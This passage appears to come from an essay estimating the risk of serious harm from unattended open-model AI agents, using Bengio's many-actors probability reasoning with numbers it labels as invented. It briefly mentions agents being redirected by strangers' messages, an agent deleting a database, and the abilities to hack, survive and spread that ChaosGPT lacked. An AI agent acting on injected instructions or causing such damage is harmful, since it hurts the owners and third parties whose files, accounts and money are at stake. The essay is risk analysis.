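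The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, and it has the same form as the many-actors formula. Bengio gives no values, so the ones here are invented. If A is 50% and B, C and D are each 90%, the middle term is 99% and the result is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 5%. If we become certain that someone will give the AI a catastrophic goal, the result stays at about 5%. If we lose confidence in our defences and lower D from 90% to 50%, it rises to about 25%. Once the middle term is close to 1, further arguments about human recklessness hardly change the estimate.

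Bengio recommends averaging the result over the plausible values of each probability, which avoids the mistake of putting an average p into the many-actors formula. He also notes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This holds if the expected number of people who would act is below one. If it is 21.6, as in the first row of the table above, giving access to a thousand times fewer people still leaves a 2% chance that somebody acts, so the risk falls only about 47-fold.

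For an ordinary unattended agent, at least four further conditions stand between deployment and serious harm.

The agent must first do something harmful. Its owner may have given it a bad goal, it may pursue a good goal badly, or a stranger may redirect it with a message. Most owners want help with ordinary tasks such as sorting files, and most runs probably end with the task done or with no result.

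It also needs the ability and access to cause serious damage. Hendrycks and colleagues called ChaosGPT harmless because it couldn't plan over long periods, break into computers, or survive and spread. Those abilities are a fair checklist for the worst cases, and a small local model that fails to produce a file a third of the time is far from having them.

The agent has to run for long enough. Deleting a database took nine seconds, but defrauding people or building a following takes days or weeks. In that time it may get stuck, as Lobstar Wilde did for six hours.

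Finally, other people have to fail to stop it or repair the damage. A host can refuse service, GitHub can close an account, and someone with a backup can restore the files.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 unattended agents does something harmful in a given year, 1 in 10 of those has the means to make the harm serious, half of those run for long enough to cause it, and 1 in 5 of those isn't stopped by anyone. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) risk of serious harm from a single deployment, even if that deployment is certain to happen.

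With 5,500 such agents, the many-actors argument applies again. If each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 94%. A change that cut the number of agents to 550, such as a stricter default in OpenClaw, would lower that chance to about 24%, although someone would still certainly be running an agent unattended. The risk of harm therefore depends far more on how many agents run unattended than on whether any do.

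But this calculation treats the agents as independent, when copies of the same model have the same weights and roughly the same abilities. A catastrophe requires abilities that may not exist yet in any model people can download. If there is only a 1% chance that current open models have an ability that a certain kind of catastrophe requires, the risk of that catastrophe can't exceed 1%, however many people leave their agents alone. Smaller harms, such as deleted files and embarrassing emails, require no special ability, so they are bound to happen with thousands of agents.

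If an open model with such abilities comes out, the agents will already be in place. Their owners have given them accounts, standing instructions and permission to act, and can switch them to the new model by changing one setting. Owners who let OpenRouter choose the model may not have to change anything.
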